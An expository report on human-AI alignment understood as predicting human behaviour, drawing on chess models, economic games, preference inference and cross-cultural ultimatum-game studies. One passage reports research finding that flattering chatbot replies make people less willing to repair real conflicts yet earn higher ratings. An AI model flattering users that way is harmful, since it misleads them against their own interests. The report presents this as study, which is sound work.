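# Human-AI alignment as prediction of human behaviour: what it means and how it is tested in games

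## What it means to align an AI with how people behave

Human-AI alignment usually means getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. In a smaller line of research, it means building systems that predict what a given group of people will actually do, including their mistakes. Researchers test these systems mainly in games, from chess to the short bargaining problems that economists give volunteers in laboratories.

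Programmers had long built chess engines to find the move a player should make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) instead trained a system called Maia on records of online games to predict the move a human at a given skill level will make. Chess sites measure skill with a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses; the average was about 1500 on Lichess, the site that supplied Maia's games. Predicting human moves changes what counts as an error. If a 1300-rated player is about to miss a winning capture and push a pawn instead, Maia is wrong if it predicts the capture, because the correct answer is the pawn push.

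McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg aim to match people decision by decision. Matching only their overall level of play would not be enough, because two players can lose equally often but make their mistakes in entirely different positions.

### The task in symbols

Behavioural alignment is the degree to which a model's distribution over actions matches that of a stated human population, over the situations of interest. A situation, x, includes whatever the model receives about the decision, such as the position on the board, or the rules of a bargaining game and the offers so far. The human choice distribution, p(a | x, g), gives the frequency with which members of g, the population whose choices the model has to predict, choose each available action a in x. The model's distribution is q(a | x, g).

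If 40% of a group would cooperate in a game, a perfectly aligned model gives cooperation a probability of 0.4. A model that always answers "defect" predicts the most common choice but is wrong about the 40% who would cooperate.

The definition also applies outside games. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a language model that is as likely to give each answer as a reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the same condition as an equation and add that researchers only ever estimate the human side of it. How good the estimate is depends on how many people faced the same x. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), about thirty people faced each of 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which gives a usable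 frequency for every problem. The paper's bargaining games run over several rounds, with offers and messages that differ each time, so only one person ever faced a given x. Nobody can observe p in those games, so researchers can only compare the model's forecast with a single recorded choice.

The variables a researcher leaves out of x also limit what the model can predict. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) cite evidence in *The Inversion Problem* that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They know of no system for automating medical judgements that takes fatigue into account. Without that input, a model can only average over fresh and tired doctors.

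The choice of g changes the task. When g is everyone, which in practice means everyone in some sample, such as all the players on a website, its distribution is the average of its subgroups' distributions, weighted by size. Errors about the subgroups can therefore cancel. Wu and Bodhwani give a made-up case with two groups of equal size, one of which picks option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates is badly wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%.

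When g is a subgroup, the model has to match the 80% and the 20% to the right subgroups. Chess models do this by rating. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), the successor to Maia, takes both players' ratings as input, sorted into bands. A researcher can therefore keep the position fixed, change only the band and see how the predicted move changes. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses this method in its experiments. However, there is less data on narrower groups. A survey with plenty of answers from women may have very few from women over 60 who share a religion.

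When g is one person, p describes that person's own tendencies, which group data conceal. Suppose 60% of a population cooperates in some game. Perhaps 60% of these people always cooperate and the rest never do, or perhaps every one of them cooperates with probability 0.6. The first case is heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people, and the second is random variation within each person. Both give the same p(a | x, g) for the population, so a model can match it perfectly without having learned anything about who cooperates. Telling the two cases apart takes several observations of the same individuals.

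Maia and Maia-2 were designed to capture how players of a given strength play, not how any particular player does, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out. A model that predicts groups well may not predict individuals well, and the reverse is also true. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built largely on economic games and personality surveys, therefore scores the two separately.

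### Prediction, approval and interests

Researchers have used "alignment" to mean that a system predicts what people do, produces what they approve of, or serves their interests. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. None of these is prediction. Alignment with revealed preferences comes closest, but it requires the system to do what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, whereas a system can predict behaviour without acting for anyone or working out what anyone wants.

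Companies train most chatbots to give answers that people approve of. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then train it further, typically on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, to produce a post-trained model. Many papers call this model "aligned", which can be confusing here because this report uses alignment to mean predicting human behaviour. Shapira and colleagues argue that such training pulls a model towards conduct that people endorse, which often differs from what they do. For example, people bluff and retaliate in negotiations, but few raters would reward a model for doing the same.

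The three can differ in a family quarrel. A man has snapped at his sister, is fairly sure that she started it, and asks a chatbot whether he was in the right. The best prediction may be that he will not speak to her for a month. The answer he would rate most highly is that he was right. If he values the relationship, some encouragement to ring her and apologise would serve him.

Experiments have found a gap between what people approve of and what is in their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering replies made participants less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right, yet participants rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. Willingness to repair a conflict is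 only an indirect measure of a person's interests.

Writers on alignment do not always distinguish between these targets. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that the literature rarely addresses even the difference between preferences and values explicitly. The phrase "behavioural alignment" also has several meanings. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a broader similarity between language models and people that includes the reasoning behind an action and how behaviour changes over time. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses it for any approach that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

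Predicting a person's behaviour accurately does not settle how to act on the prediction. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart" pantry that learns its owner's eating habits and restocks to match. The owner finishes any bag of crisps within reach, so the pantry orders bigger bags. Its predictions are accurate, but he ends up eating more crisps than he wants to. Matching behaviour is also weak evidence of shared values. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that agreement in outputs cannot show whether a model will stay aligned or only appears aligned in a narrow test.

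### What the predictions are for

Tang and colleagues want their chess model to be used for teaching and as a partner that people can relate to. An ordinary engine shows a learner the near-perfect move, but not how the learner could realistically have found it. A model that covers both 1300-rated and 1500-rated players can show what the stronger group sees and the weaker group misses, which a tutor can teach next. A partner that predicts a particular mistake can prepare for it. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) have similar uses in mind for the models in *Chessformer*, the largest of which picks the human's actual move 57.1% of the time.

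Social scientists instead want research participants who cost almost nothing. They describe a person to a language model by age, gender and education, present an experiment and record the answer. They also build "digital twins" by giving the model one real person's interviews and past survey answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes researchers who use simulations to decide which study to run next from those who replace human answers with simulated ones.

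q must meet a much higher standard if it is to stand in for people. Hullman and colleagues review a comparison of language models with human samples across 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with human samples. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence of whether people would show the effect.

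These purposes call for different populations. A tutor needs to know about one learner, or at least about learners of that strength, while a simulated experiment needs the whole spread of answers. An ordinary assistant may not need to match any population's distribution of answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the advice 25 language models gave in everyday dilemmas with the choices of ten people per dilemma. Where people split about evenly, a model asked repeatedly still gave the same advice about nine times in ten. They treat this gap as a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should choose its advice at random to match how people split.

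### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A payoff is a number that represents this result, which might be money in an experiment or a win or loss in chess. A strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation the player might meet, and it may involve chance, as in "bluff one time in three". A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

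In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a promise. Typical payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

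That holds for a one-shot game, which two players play once. In a repeated game they play several rounds, and a strategy can depend on earlier moves, for instance by cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. If both know which round is the last, the theory still leads to defection in every round. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the end is uncertain, the threat of future defection can sustain cooperation. For a predictor, x now includes the history and grows with every round.

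In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say $10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this offers the least possible. An even split can also be a Nash equilibrium if the responder plans to refuse anything below $5. Theorists usually reject that equilibrium because a responder who wanted only money would not carry out the threat after a low offer. Real responders often refuse low offers, though, and real proposers commonly offer something near half.

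An equilibrium is a benchmark, and how well it predicts people varies. Across 2,416 one-shot games with two players and two options each, Shapira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the equilibrium probabilities and what people chose. The equilibrium is a fair guide to how people play these simple games, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. Playing a game well is therefore a different skill from predicting how people will play it. Huang and colleagues test the two skills separately, with some tasks that require a model to imitate human players and another that requires it to beat them.

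### Why games, and what they leave out

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess for reasons that partly apply to other games. Machines already play it better than any human, so a lack of playing strength does not limit which players a model can imitate. Websites record each move and the position in which it was made, and people played more than a billion games online in 2019. Players from beginners to the world champion have accurate ratings.

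Economic games rarely come with such ratings, but they let an experimenter change only one rule at a time. In the trust game, one player receives $10 and may send any part of it to another, who receives three times that amount and may return some. Xie and colleagues use a version of the dictator game that is identical except that the second player can return nothing. In the human results they cite, people sent an average of $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, so about $2.4 seems to depend on the hope of getting something back. A model that sent $6.0 in both games would match the human average in the trust game, but its behaviour would not depend on whether a return was possible. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game. Xie and colleagues count this as human-like anticipation of a return. The difference is in the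 same direction as the human one, but only a quarter of the size.

The laboratory control that makes this comparison possible also removes much of ordinary life. Players do not choose the game, and the instructions tell them their options. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes a related limit, based on earlier studies: language models reproduce many well-known human behaviours when the decision problem is clearly specified, but it remains unclear how well they do so when people must first work out what the information means for their choice.

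Experimenters control even the payoffs only partly, because they set the amounts of money but not what people care about. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 for something outside the rules of the game, perhaps fairness or the satisfaction of punishing a greedy offer. A model has to learn from people's choices how much that is worth to different people.

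## Deciding whether to predict conduct or serve wishes

Suppose an assistant is helping someone sell a used car. The buyer makes a low offer and says there is a cheaper car across town. An assistant that expects people to negotiate honestly will believe this, but one that expects them to negotiate as they really do will consider that the buyer may be bluffing. It will also consider that the buyer might walk out in irritation over a counter-offer that would have suited both sides, or that the seller might give in too early because the conversation has become awkward.

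The obvious objection to predicting conduct is that a system that copies people also copies their faults. If the assistant negotiated by imitating human sellers, it would lie about rival buyers and accept bad offers as often as they do. Similarly, a system that accurately imitated a tired radiologist would miss the same tumours.

A developer can separate an assistant's forecast of what people will do from its choice of what to do itself. Suppose an assistant is selling a client's car and predicts that the buyer would pay $5,000 with probability 0.6 and $5,500 with probability 0.5. If the unsold car is worth nothing to the client, asking $5,000 brings in $3,000 on average and asking $5,500 brings in $2,750, so the assistant should ask for $5,000. The forecast takes account of the buyer's bluffs and temper, but the assistant does not have to copy them. It still needs a goal, because the client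 may want a quick sale more than a high price, or may be selling to a friend.

A second objection is harder to answer, because the same forecasts are useful to people who mean harm. A buyer who knows that the client concedes when conversations get awkward can create that awkwardness on purpose. Whether it is wrong to use a forecast against someone depends on who is predicting whom. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (2020) describes a repeated game in which volunteers played attackers and computer programs defended against them. Two of the four programs used a model of human decision-making to track the individual attacker. Few people would object if a bank used such a program against a thief.

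People can sometimes protect themselves by becoming harder to predict. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (2022) cites earlier evidence that people behave more predictably when nobody threatens to exploit them. In its own experiments with simple games, however, participants as a group chose almost at random even when their opponents did not try to exploit them. Choosing at random gives some protection in a game where it is a good strategy, but it does little for a shopper who does not know that a seller is forecasting what they will pay.

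A developer could instead forbid the system to manipulate people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own goals. To apply that definition, the system has to know those goals.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what people want

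Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that try to infer what a person wants from what they do. They estimate a reward function, R, which scores how much the person wants each outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine R.

The proof describes a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and lapses of attention. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation, so p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the AI already knows π perfectly, so collecting more data cannot help. The AI has to split π into p and R, but any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces π.

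Take the 1300-rated chess player who pushes a pawn and misses a winning capture. All of these descriptions fit every move the player makes:

| What the player wants | How the player plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, but overlooks some captures |
| Nothing at all | Makes these moves whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
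| To avoid making exactly these moves | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | Mistakes every goal for its opposite, then plans like the player who wants to win |

Anyone who knows chess will say that the player wanted to win. An AI that acted on one of the other descriptions could do great harm, for example by helping the player to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as regret, the gap between what a person gets and what the best policy would have got them, judged by their true reward function. Applying an earlier theorem, they show that whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. The person's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, including that one.

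The natural remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and it helps in some cases. If a responder in the ultimatum game refuses every offer below $4, "dislikes unfair offers" is a shorter explanation than "wants only money, and slips up each time the offer is low". Simplicity is also a reasonable guide for choosing between models that only forecast behaviour.

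Simplicity does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A programmer can turn the player who wants to win into the player who wants to lose by reversing both the goal and the planner's response to goals. That takes a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. The other three strange descriptions in the table are also close to the shortest possible, because a program can build each of them from the policy with a few more instructions.

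Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible description is longer than these, but this is less certain. One of their arguments is that it has to contain a lot of information about human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational. These arguments show that the sensible description is long, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible description might still be the shortest way to generate it. Even if it were, the reversed version would be almost as short.

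Ruling out the player who wants to lose therefore requires an assumption that does not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. A common one is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the player who wants to lose, but it goes wrong when errors are systematic. If a player misses the same kind of capture every time, this assumption may lead us to conclude that the player does not want to make it. People seem to share richer assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

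None of this prevents a system from forecasting the player's moves. It becomes a problem when a system has to act for someone, because somebody then has to choose an assumption for inferring that person's wishes from their behaviour.

### Writing the goal down instead

A developer can state the goal outright instead of inferring it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) stated goals as two utility functions, which are formulas for how much an agent values each outcome. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices with the highest value under each formula.

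The first formula describes *homo economicus*, who cares only about the payoff he expects given how he thinks others will play. The second describes *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone did the same:

utility = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff, given beliefs about the other player) + κ × (own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

The weight κ runs from 0, which is pure self-interest, up towards 1. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

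Their training examples come from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The agent is assumed to believe, based on data from human players, that 28% of people cooperate after the first player cooperates and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. Moving first, it can expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. *Homo economicus* therefore cooperates when moving first, but it defects in response to cooperation because it gets 90 instead of 81. *Homo moralis* responds to cooperation by cooperating. If both players cooperate in both roles, each gets 81, whereas if both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, they average 62.

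Each agent learned from 400 worked examples like this one. Human behaviour enters the formulas only through the beliefs, and neither formula is meant to reproduce what people do. GPT-4o did not behave like people before the training either. Across six versions of the game, 30% of human participants cooperated when moving first, while GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time. Human cooperation ranged from 18% to 43% as the payoffs changed, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%.

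The training changed the model considerably but did not fully give it the intended goals. The self-interested agent stopped returning cooperation altogether, as its formula requires. But in an ultimatum game outside its training, it always refused 15 points from an 85–15 split and got 10 instead, although 81% of people accepted. In the trust game it gave money back 55% of the time, although keeping the money always paid more. Lu and colleagues acknowledge inconsistencies between the agents' choices and their stated beliefs, and suggest that the small training set may be part of the reason.

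The agents also lacked a well-known human inconsistency. In a survey about self-driving cars, people tended to approve of a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. But when asked to imagine a family member on board, they were more willing to buy a car that protects its passengers (46 on a 100-point scale) than one that would sacrifice them (27). Both trained agents and GPT-4o without the extra training preferred to buy the car that saves more lives, so a sales forecast based on any of the three would have been wrong.

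Stated goals are more useful for a system that acts. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices in a simulated market where competition would lead to a price of 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, two copies of ordinary GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, two self-interested agents 1.73 and two moral agents 1.64. Each pairing was run only three times, but the agents' goals appear to affect what customers pay. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, argue that the main benefit of stating goals is that a regulator can see how much weight an agent gives to a value such as guilt or envy and dispute that weight. They add that a handful of parameters can summarise any set of choices, so the parameters are useful only if they predict what an agent does in new settings.

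### Base models against post-trained models

Researchers often use chatbots to simulate people. Most chatbots have no explicit utility function, only post-training, and Shapira and colleagues tested whether that post-training makes the simulations worse.

They collected 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The pairs came from 23 model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each model had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of multi-round game:

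- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round (1,788 decisions to accept or refuse).
- In persuasion, a seller described a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds and profited from every sale, whether the product was good or bad (3,180 decisions to buy or not).
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged prices, and either could leave to deal with someone else (1,182 decisions).
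- In the repeated matrix games, which came from an experiment by Akata and colleagues, 195 people played ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and of a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes (3,900 decisions).

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, followed by an unfinished answer. They then read off the probability of each possible next word, without having the model play or write anything. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, its forecast of acceptance was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. They calculated the correlation between these forecasts and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability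 on the relevant words, or if both models had correlations below 0.3.

They ran the same contest on two sets of simpler decisions, the one-shot games and lottery choices mentioned earlier.

| Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
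| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Some differences within pairs were large. In bargaining, predictions from the base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.39 with human decisions, compared with −0.27 for the post-trained version. The post-trained model tended to give higher odds of acceptance to offers that people refused than to offers they accepted.

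The wording of the prompt does not seem to explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a participant had decided made no difference either. With that instruction, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

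The advantage depends on the history of play. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round onwards they lost 82 to 4. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though chance could explain margins that small. Both models in a pair face the same people and the same rules in every round, so the reversal in bargaining is good evidence that history matters. It also counts against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's ability to predict, since a damaged model should do worse in the first round too.

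### How training for approval could distort a forecast

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by the way post-training changes probabilities. A common method rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving away from the base model. The training maximises the average reward minus β times the size of the move, so a small β lets the model move further. At the best solution, no shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. This requires r(x) − β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every answer x, and rearranging gives

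π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Here x is an answer the model might give, whereas in the earlier definition it was a situation. π₀(x) is the answer's probability under the base model, r(x) is its reward, and π*(x) is its probability after training. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose people forgive a broken promise half the time and retaliate otherwise, and the base model predicts this correctly. Raters approve of forgiving, so it gets a reward of 1, while retaliating gets 0. With β = 0.5, the training multiplies the probability of forgiving by exp(2), about 7.39, and that of retaliating by 1. Forgiving rises to 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%, and retaliating falls to 12%. If 90% of people retaliated and the base model predicted this correctly, the trained model would predict that only 55% do. If 88% of people forgave and the base model wrongly predicted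 50%, the same training would make the prediction accurate.

This would account for the results if people behave in approved ways in simple decisions but depart from them once they have a history with each other. Shapira and colleagues offer some support for this. In the one-shot games, where the Nash equilibrium predicts people fairly well, the post-trained models' forecasts correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

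However, "normative" has two senses in this evidence. It can mean what raters like, which is presumably cooperation and fairness, or what game theory prescribes, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The formula can explain the one-shot results only if post-training also rewarded textbook answers to textbook problems. That is plausible, since developers train models to solve problems correctly, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards used to train any of the models. A uniform preference for accepting offers would also not explain the losses in bargaining, because it would raise every forecast of acceptance without changing their order. To turn a positive correlation into a negative one, the distortion must vary with the history of the game.

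### How far the comparison can be trusted

Correlation shows whether a model's forecasts rise and fall with people's choices, but not whether the probabilities are right. If people accept three offers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, a model that forecasts 70%, 80% and 90% scores as well as one that gets all three right. Behavioural alignment requires the probabilities to match, so the model with the higher correlation could still be less aligned. A different measure of error might change some of the results.

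The 213 wins show that base models predict better than their post-trained partners, but most of the forecasts were still weak. Only four comparisons included a model with a correlation of 0.5 or more. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster cannot achieve a high correlation with single decisions that are close to a coin toss.

The overall result does not depend on the exclusions. With no filters, base models still won clearly, by 380 to 100, though the margin was smaller. The result for persuasion is the least secure of the four. Shapira and colleagues write that base models won a statistically significant majority under every combination of filters, but two of the persuasion results they report, 40 to 28 and 39 to 28, are not significant. They also treat all comparisons as independent in their significance tests, although 32 of the 120 pairs belong to the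 Qwen family and some pairs share the same post-trained model. The direction of the overall result is not in doubt, but they underestimate the probability that it arose by chance, which they report as extremely small.

In all four families of multi-round games, people played against language models or against moves worked out in advance from GPT-4. In three families, participants saw only an ordinary name such as Alice and were not told what they were playing against. In the fourth, the matrix games, they knew the opponent might be artificial. The participants' choices were real, but they were responding to offers and messages from machines. Two people bargaining with each other might produce a different history of offers and messages, and the study cannot show whether base models would predict their choices equally well.

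The comparison was also limited to models with a published base version, and the largest one tested had about 72 billion parameters. The base models' advantage grew with size within this range, so there is no sign that it would disappear in larger models. The models also had to forecast in a single step, without reasoning first. A post-trained model that first reasoned about how an annoyed buyer might react could do better than these results suggest.

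### People misjudge how closely AI matches them

If users could tell where a model departs from human behaviour, they could correct for it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether users can tell. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States to make nine economic decisions for small sums of money. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice.

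Participants expected the AI to choose much as people do, but it did not. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 57% of participants cooperated. On average they predicted that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time. He and colleagues score such predictions on a scale from 0, where the average prediction equals the average human choice, to 1, where it equals the AI's. Here the prediction was 41 percentage points from the AI's choice and 6 from the human one, so the score is 1 − 41/(41 + 6), or 0.13. Scores across the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

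The models can err by being less agreeable than people as well as more. GPT-4o was more generous than people when dividing money, giving away 49 tokens out of 100 where people gave 27, but it was far less cooperative than people in the prisoner's dilemma. In Lu and colleagues' version of that game, however, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time. The two studies used different payoffs and instructions, and in Lu and colleagues' game the second player could see the first player's move. A user who had seen the model play one version would have been badly wrong about how it played the other.

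Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own tastes to about the same degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate. They expected 56% to cooperate, and 55% did. More experience with AI tools did not noticeably improve predictions of the AI.

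He and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how this leads people to hand over too many decisions, and how a better AI can make things worse. Suppose the loss equals the square of the error, and a person who goes with a default choice expects to lose 1. If they let an AI that is off by 8 decide, they would lose 64. If they perceive only 15% of its error, they expect to lose 1.2², or 1.44, so they sensibly keep the decision. If an improved AI is off by 6, they expect to lose only 0.9², or 0.81. They then hand the decision over and lose 36, unless they expect a smaller loss than 0.81 from studying the problem themselves.

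The experiment tested one model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may come closer to what people expect on average. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes is more likely to last. If people with different preferences ask an AI the same question and get the same answer, that answer cannot match what each of them would have chosen.

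## Choosing the population and collecting its play

Researchers can only record what a particular group did in a particular version of a game. A model that matches those records may mispredict another group's choices, or the same group's choices when more money is at stake. He and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-4o with people in the United States, and the gaps might have been different with a sample from another country.

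### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

For years economists got similar results from the ultimatum game wherever they ran it, but they ran it almost entirely with university students. Students offer 40% to 45% of the money on average, and their most common offer is half. They refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average and almost never refused an offer.

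Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, went on to compare 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. In all, 564 pairs played the game once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. In most places the researchers first tested whether people understood the rules and excluded those who did not. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58%. Responders differed as well, as six of the groups show:

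| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | (invented offers only) | (invented offers only) |

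The Tsimane and the Gnau made similar offers, but the Tsimane accepted every one and the Gnau refused 40% of them. The Gnau and another New Guinea group, the Au, refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. A model that assumes people are always more likely to accept a larger offer would be wrong about both groups.

Averaging over such groups can produce an average that describes none of them. For example, the midpoint between the Machiguenga and Lamalera averages is 42%, which happens to be a typical average for students.

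### Explanations and their critics

To explain the differences, the field researchers ranked the societies on several features of economic life by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Two measures predicted offers: how much a livelihood depends on cooperating with people outside the immediate family, and a combined ranking of market trade, settlement size and political complexity. Together they accounted for 47% of the variance in average offers between societies. The team's first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), put the figure at 68% using a slightly different measure. Such estimates shift easily because there are so few societies.

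Some groups' play resembles their daily life. Machiguenga families are largely self-sufficient, while the Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide each catch by fixed rules. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, which may be why the Au and Gnau turned down generous offers.

The Orma of Kenya played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. They called it "the harambee game", after local collections for schools and roads to which richer households are expected to give more. Richer Orma gave more in this game, but not in the ultimatum game. People may therefore treat an unfamiliar game as a situation they know, and which situation comes to mind depends on where they live.

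Other researchers disputed what the results show in commentaries published with Henrich and colleagues' article. The economist Ken Binmore argued that inexperienced players begin with whatever social norm the game brings to mind and then adapt. He cited a public goods experiment in which about 90% of players contributed nothing after repeated play against new opponents. On this view, one-shot games show how people play at first, and experienced players' behaviour would need a separate forecast.

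Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban objected that researchers cannot assign people to cultures at random, so the comparison cannot show that markets or cooperation cause higher offers. Henrich and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which way the causation runs, or entirely rule out that differences between experimenters affected the results. But these objections weaken the explanations for the differences more than the evidence that the differences exist. When the same experimenter used the same procedure, average offers were 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles.

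A forecaster can use a group difference without knowing its cause, but knowing someone's group may not help much. Group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. The rest was variation within groups, which sex, age, education and relative wealth did not consistently predict. Because each proposer played only once, we cannot tell from the data whether this variation reflects lasting differences between people or whether the same people would have made different offers the next day.

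Nationality can also be too broad. The Achuar and Quichua of one district in Ecuador often intermarry, and the experimenter paired them with each other at random. Achuar proposers still offered 43% on average, while Quichua proposers offered 25%.

### Students and other convenient samples

Henrich and colleagues started the project because it was unclear whether earlier findings reflected human nature or the habits of students. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had played the ultimatum game in similar ways. This could be because the pattern is universal, or because these students had more in common with each other than with most people in the world.

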